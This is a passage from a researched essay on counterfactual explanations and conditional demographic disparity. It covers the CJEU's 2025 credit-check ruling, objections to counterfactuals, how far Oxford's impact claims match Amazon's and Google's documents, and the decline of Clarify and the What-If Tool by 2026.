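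The choice also suits the tool's audience of practitioners. Wachter and colleagues complained that machine-learning researchers had mostly treated explanation as a way to debug systems and inform other programmers, and they wanted something a refused applicant could use. Wexler and colleagues start with the applicant's question of what would have to change for her to get the loan. They replace it with the question of who is the most similar person who did get it, which they think practitioners usually care about more. A developer can follow up by editing values, but an applicant would learn only that someone similar got the loan, without learning why.

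### The 2025 ruling on automated credit checks

The judgment in the Dun & Bradstreet case, about the refused phone contract, is worded more cautiously on counterfactual explanations than the press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). In paragraph 62, the CJEU leaves the decision to the Vienna court that had asked for guidance. For profiling of this kind, that court "could, inter alia, find" it transparent and intelligible enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. A national court may therefore accept a counterfactual explanation, but the judgment does not oblige companies to provide one.

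A counterfactual may not be enough by itself. Paragraph 61 requires an explanation that lets the customer understand which of her data the company used. The invented applicant who is told only about the £36,000 would not learn that her years in the job counted, so a cautious lender would also list the data behind the decision. The lender would also have to compute the counterfactual from the model it used, because the judges require an explanation of the procedure "actually applied". Dun & Bradstreet had sent the customer information suggesting that her credit standing was very good.

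Before the judgment, the CJEU's Advocate General, who advises the judges by proposing an answer, gave his opinion. He wanted companies to describe their method, their criteria and the weight given to each, which is more than a counterfactual contains. He thought that anonymised examples of similar cases could help people understand a decision, but that companies need not hand over other people's personal data. This matters for Google's method because the nearest counterfactual is another customer's record. His footnotes cite the 2017 article in which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi denied that a right to explanation exists, but his list of literature on the subject omits the counterfactual paper. Paragraph 62 of the judgment cites no source.

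The EU's AI Act also grants a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of some decisions based on high-risk AI systems. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) quotes that provision and adapts counterfactual explanations to generative AI.

### Objections and replies

A refusal usually has many valid counterfactuals, and whoever picks one has some power over the applicant. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) give the example of a lender who tells an applicant how to qualify for a high-interest loan because it is the most profitable. She may never learn that a different change would have got her a cheaper one. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds that most research still considers only the "closest" input with a different outcome, and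 it sets out several other types of counterfactual.

Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several diverse counterfactuals, which their search produces when it starts from different points. Others propose interactive tools that let applicants try out changes. Barocas and colleagues reply that companies would resist such tools because enough answers would reveal the model. A few answers probably reveal little about a large model, so this is mainly a problem for interactive tools open to the public.

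Some counterfactuals describe changes that are impossible, or impossible to make without changing something else. If the invented applicant takes a new job at £36,000, her years in the job fall to zero, so she has 36 points and still doesn't get the loan. If she stays for two more years and gets a £2,000 raise, she has exactly 40 points and gets it. Barocas and colleagues use a similar example to argue that features are not actions. Later methods exclude impossible changes, and Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating changes in income and career together. But they reject a causal model of how all the features affect each other, which would be a fuller solution, because it is too difficult to build and to explain to the public. They also point out that a counterfactual can help someone notice an error in her data, in which case she only needs to get the record corrected.

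Excluding impossible changes would rule out "if you were white", which is useless as advice to a law student but is the most important thing the Oxford experiment revealed about the network. Barocas and colleagues warn that explanations limited to what people can easily change could hide a decision that depended on race. A person who wants to contest a decision may therefore need a different counterfactual from someone who wants to reapply.

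The answer also depends on the distance measure. In the Oxford experiments, the search with unscaled distances raised one white student's grade average from 2.7 to an impossible 8.4. With the MAD, it left the average alone and raised the LSAT score from 18.3 to 34.9. Scaling removes the absurd results, but the answer still depends on the scale. Barocas and colleagues imagine two lenders whose different data lead one to equate a year in a job with $5,000 of income and the other with $10,000. If the MAD in the invented example were four years instead of two, the nearest change would be three more years in the job, at a distance of 0.75, and the lender would give the applicant different advice even though the model was the same.

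Wachter and colleagues call their measure a sensible first choice, to be refined for each subject and task, and Google lets users supply their own measure. Barocas and colleagues would prefer to measure how much money, effort or time a change would take. Applicants care about this, but the amount varies from person to person, and a lender could estimate it only by collecting far more information about each applicant's life.

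Finally, a counterfactual can go out of date. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a loan applicant who assumes that her explanation will still hold when she is two years older. With a complex model it may not, and the paper proposes "Explanation Cards" to address this. Lenders also retrain their models. According to Barocas and colleagues, the Oxford researchers respond that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the recommended change gets the loan even if the model has changed since. The promise would also have to cover applicants who go beyond the recommended change. The census network rated small capital gains lower than no gains at all, and a credit model with a similar dip could approve an applicant at £36,000 and refuse her at £38,000.

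## What the record shows about practical influence

### How the research reached Amazon and Google

Amazon found CDD when Sanjiv Das, a finance professor at Santa Clara University who also works for the company as an Amazon Scholar, came across *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* while reviewing the literature for the team that built Clarify. He told Amazon Science that the paper was the only one in that review he could call a delight to read, and that CDD is his favourite metric in the product. He liked that it can detect reversals like the one at Berkeley.

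Russell probably moved to Amazon only after the launch, so his job there is unlikely to be how the research reached Clarify. He also did not co-write the Clarify paper by Hardt and colleagues, although Das did. Most likely, Amazon was already using Russell's work when it hired him.

According to the University of Oxford, the funders of Wachter's research included DeepMind, which Google owns, as well as public and charitable bodies. Oxford does not specify which papers DeepMind funded. The What-If Tool came from another part of Google, and Wexler and colleagues thank only their own research groups and the tool's users. Nothing here suggests that Wachter's work was cited because of the grant, but the funding is relevant because Oxford presents Google's adoption of the research as proof of impact.

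It is unclear how the counterfactual paper reached the What-If team. Wexler and colleagues started with a prototype that let people edit a record and run the model again, then added features over 15 months of testing with users. They don't say who suggested searching for counterfactuals or whether that person had read the Oxford paper.

### Oxford's claims and the companies' documents

Universities write impact case studies to persuade assessors that their research mattered, so the wording is likely to be generous. Oxford's case study on Wachter covers the period up to December 2020, the month Clarify launched. Oxford could therefore report that Amazon had adopted CDD, but had almost no time to find out whether anyone used it.

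Oxford says CDD was "coined and described" in the fairness paper. The paper coined the name, but its authors acknowledge that the measure dates from 2013. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) goes further and credits legal scholars with introducing a version of the measure itself.

Oxford also claims that Amazon uses CDD as a "baseline" measurement, as does the Academy of Social Sciences' *Making fairer decisions*, but Amazon's documents don't support this. CDD is one of 19 measures in the sample report, and Hardt and colleagues explain that they considered offering fewer but chose a wide range because the right measure depends on the application. The word "baseline" probably comes from the fairness paper, which proposes CDD as a standard first piece of evidence. Oxford presented the researchers' hope for the measure as a description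 of Amazon's product.

The claim about Google is weaker still. Oxford writes that Google "acknowledges that the tool is directly underpinned by Wachter's research", and cites the tool's FAQ and the paper by Wexler and colleagues. But the FAQ only lists the Oxford paper as further reading, and Wexler and colleagues credit Wachter with the term. They say their motivation for the tool as a whole was to generalise earlier work on visualising fairness by a team that included two of the tool's authors.

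Oxford says Google also built counterfactual explanations into its cloud services, making them available to tens of thousands of businesses. The source is Google's November 2019 announcement of Explainable AI, which Oxford also uses for a quotation from the broadcaster Sky praising the What-If Tool. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release is narrower, describing the What-If interface "for TensorFlow and GoogleCloud". Oxford's claim therefore probably means that cloud customers could use the What-If Tool on their models, in which case it counts the same adoption twice. Google Cloud has since announced the end of its explanation service, Vertex Explainable AI, and suggests SHAP and a similar method, LIME, as alternatives. Neither produces counterfactuals, so counterfactuals are less likely to have been central to the service.

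In its case study, Oxford claims that counterfactual explanations offer "the only practical means" of explaining automated decisions in a way people can understand. Within months, the British lender Zopa provided a counterexample by using SHAP to explain suspected frauds to its underwriters. Oxford also lists IBM, Accenture, Vodafone South Africa and the drone insurer Flock as users of counterfactual explanations, but gives a corroborating contact only for Vodafone.

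Oxford has better evidence of influence on regulators. Wachter's 2017 article on the right to explanation had warned that companies could escape the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions by adding a token human. The following year, the EU's data protection authorities said in their guidelines that human oversight must be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". They put that article and the counterfactual paper on their recommended reading list, though this doesn't prove that Wachter caused the change. In Britain, the House of Lords proposed four amendments that Oxford links to her evidence, but all four were later dropped.

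### What people did with Clarify and the What-If Tool

Hardt and colleagues report that in the first few months after launch, 36% of Clarify jobs computed bias measures and 64% computed feature importance. SageMaker AutoPilot, which builds models automatically, generated 54% of the feature importance jobs. Without those, bias jobs would make up about 55% of the total, assuming that both figures cover the same period and that AutoPilot ran no bias jobs. The customers who set up their own jobs may have cared slightly more about bias than about feature importance.

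The number of jobs is also a poor guide to the number of customers. Well over half of the bias jobs came from monitoring, which can run every hour, so a single company could account for a large share of them. Hardt and colleagues give percentages but no totals.

No usage figure for CDD alone appears to be public. CDD was probably one of the less popular measures, because customers have to choose a conditioning attribute before Clarify can compute it, and most of the other measures don't need one. Amazon's visual interface also preselects only a small set of measures to avoid overwhelming people, and customers often struggled to fill in the configuration correctly. This evidence is indirect, and a few large customers could have run CDD every day without anyone outside Amazon knowing.

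Amazon chose SHAP for explanations after considering the alternatives. Hardt and colleagues mention the "growing impetus" to base explanations on counterfactuals, but they wanted a method that worked with any model that produces a score and needed no access to the model's internals. They also valued SHAP's mathematical properties and its results in benchmarks. Google's counterfactual search would have met the requirement to work without access to internals, but the original Oxford search would not have.

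Wexler and colleagues' three published case studies show which parts of the What-If Tool were useful. A researcher at a large technology company edited records and looked at partial dependence plots, and found that a model was ignoring a feature. A software engineer compared two models that predicted a health measurement, and plots of the data led the engineer to a bug that had swapped each patient's first and last readings. Neither account mentions the nearest counterfactual.

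In the third case, a group of MIT students took more than 150,000 records of stops by the Boston police and used a sample to train a model that imitated officers' decisions to search or frisk people. They hadn't planned to look closely at which officer was involved. But for many records, the nearest counterfactual was identical except for the officer and the date and time. They concluded that the officer mattered more to the prediction than age, gender or race.

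That conclusion may be partly due to Google's distance measure. If the students stored the officer's identity as a category, a mismatch would add little to the distance, because two records chosen at random would rarely share an officer. The tool would then tend to pick neighbours with a different officer. The officer evidently affected some predictions, but the nearest counterfactual alone can't establish that the officer mattered more than race. Even so, this case is the closest to what the Oxford researchers wanted, because outsiders examined a public authority's decisions. But the students had to build the model themselves, and nobody the police had searched received an explanation.

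### How organisations test for fairness

Lenders are among the most likely serious users of a bias measure. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors in the United States, where lenders have tested for discrimination for decades. Participants named tests including adverse impact ratios, which compare groups' approval rates, and standardised mean differences, which compare their average scores. CDD was not among the tests named, but this is weak evidence that it lacks influence, because the Oxford researchers designed their proposal for European law.

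Participants from the lenders said that they tested mainly because regulators regularly examine them, and much less because customters might sue. One said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". Although the law covers other groups, firms mostly tested for race and sex because they thought this satisfied regulators. When the US consumer finance regulator indicated that lenders could estimate race from surnames and addresses, many companies took this as permission to start testing. A European regulator that similarly named CDD would probably do more to get it used than Amazon did.

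Many American lenders keep data on race and sex away from the people who build models, because they fear that using it would count as discrimination. Clarify was designed to let model builders measure bias as part of their ordinary workflow, which these lenders would not allow. Some firms are relaxing this separation. One lender gives its model builders an automatic estimate of bias but limits how often they can run it, in case they work out the demographic data from repeated runs.

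Outside finance, fairness testing seems less systematic. De Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, interviewed 22 people at a South American software company and found that most fairness testing was improvised. Teams used general measures such as accuracy and recall, and complained that they had no specialised tools, although Amazon, Google and IBM had released such tools years earlier. However, conditional demographic disparity would have been poorly suited to some of their projects, such as sign-language translation and facial recognition. In earlier interviews summarised in *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025), practitioners wanted toolkits that were easier to fit into their work and that taught them the concepts.

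The clearest example of a company's data being measured this way comes from Denmark and didn't involve Clarify. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, co-written by an employee of Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, cites the Oxford paper and covers 58,765 recruitment jobs over 27 months. The study divides women's selection rate by men's, so 1 means parity. The ratio was 0.70 for the top candidates an algorithm recommended, 0.81 for those whom recruiters contacted after searching on their own, and 0.85 when recruiters looked at the recommendations first and then searched for more people.

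These headline figures are labelled conditional, but they compare women and men across all the CVs available online, and the researchers acknowledge that conditioning on the whole database gives ordinary demographic parity. In a further analysis, they conditioned on job category and found that women were overrepresented among the people contacted in only 13 of 87 categories.

### The tools in 2026

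Amazon stopped accepting new Clarify customers on 30 July 2026. According to AWS's *Clarify availability change*, existing customers can keep using the service, but Amazon plans no new features. The company advises people to compute the bias measures themselves and use the free SHAP library directly. Google Cloud deprecated Vertex Explainable AI on 16 March 2026 and will shut it down a year later.

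Development of the What-If Tool has nearly stopped, though Google hasn't withdrawn it. RepositoryStats, a site that tracks open-source projects, dates the latest release to October 2021. Ecosyste.ms, a similar site, dates the latest code change to September 2024. In April 2025 it counted 91 open issues, a figure that seems to include proposed changes. The latest thread listed in the tool's official discussion group is from October 2023.

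The What-If Tool's decline is fairly normal for fairness software. In *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?*, Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025) examined 61 open-source fairness tools and classed only 32% as active. More than half had become inactive within three years. Tools from industry generally did better than those from universities, but interest in the What-If Tool spiked early and then declined.

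The group behind the What-If Tool also has a newer tool, which Google Research's *The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT)* introduced in 2020 for examining language models. It is now called the Learning Interpretability Tool, and according to Google PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, it handles text, images and tables and runs in the same kinds of notebooks as the What-If Tool. Someone starting today could use it for much of the same work, but Google PAIR's *Tools & Platforms* still listed both tools in January 2026, without naming either as a replacement for the other.

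### Whether the formulas can outlive the products

AWS describes Clarify's bias measures as "standardized arithmetic" that customers can reproduce with common software. That is true of CDD, which takes only a few lines of code. Amazon has published its own version, which anyone can copy, so people could still use CDD if Clarify were shut down. The Danish study shows that people inside a company can adopt the idea without buying a product. Counterfactual explanations depend even less on Google than CDD does on Amazon, because researchers have developed many other ways to compute them.

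Amazon built Clarify because customers found it tedious to assemble bias checks from open-source parts, and it is now returning that work to them. Conditional demographic disparity (CDD) is especially likely to be dropped in the move, because it isn't among the four bias measures named in AWS's migration advice. The advice also describes the post-training measures as functions of each group's prediction counts, but CDD needs separate counts for every subgroup. AWS refers customers to its manual for exact formulas, and the manual's formula for CDD is wrong.

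The closures also suggest that demand for packaged tools to check conventional models was probably weak, since a company rarely closes a fast-growing service to new customers. They are much weaker evidence about demand for CDD, because Amazon closed the whole of Clarify, including the SHAP explanations that customers used heavily and that AWS still recommends. Both companies were also shifting towards generative AI. Google now directs users of its old text-classification service to Gemini, and AWS offers a managed service for evaluating generative models, though it acknowledges that this doesn't replace bias detection for conventional ones. Lenders and employers still use conventional models, but if the American interviews are a guide, they will compute CDD when a regulator or a court asks for it.
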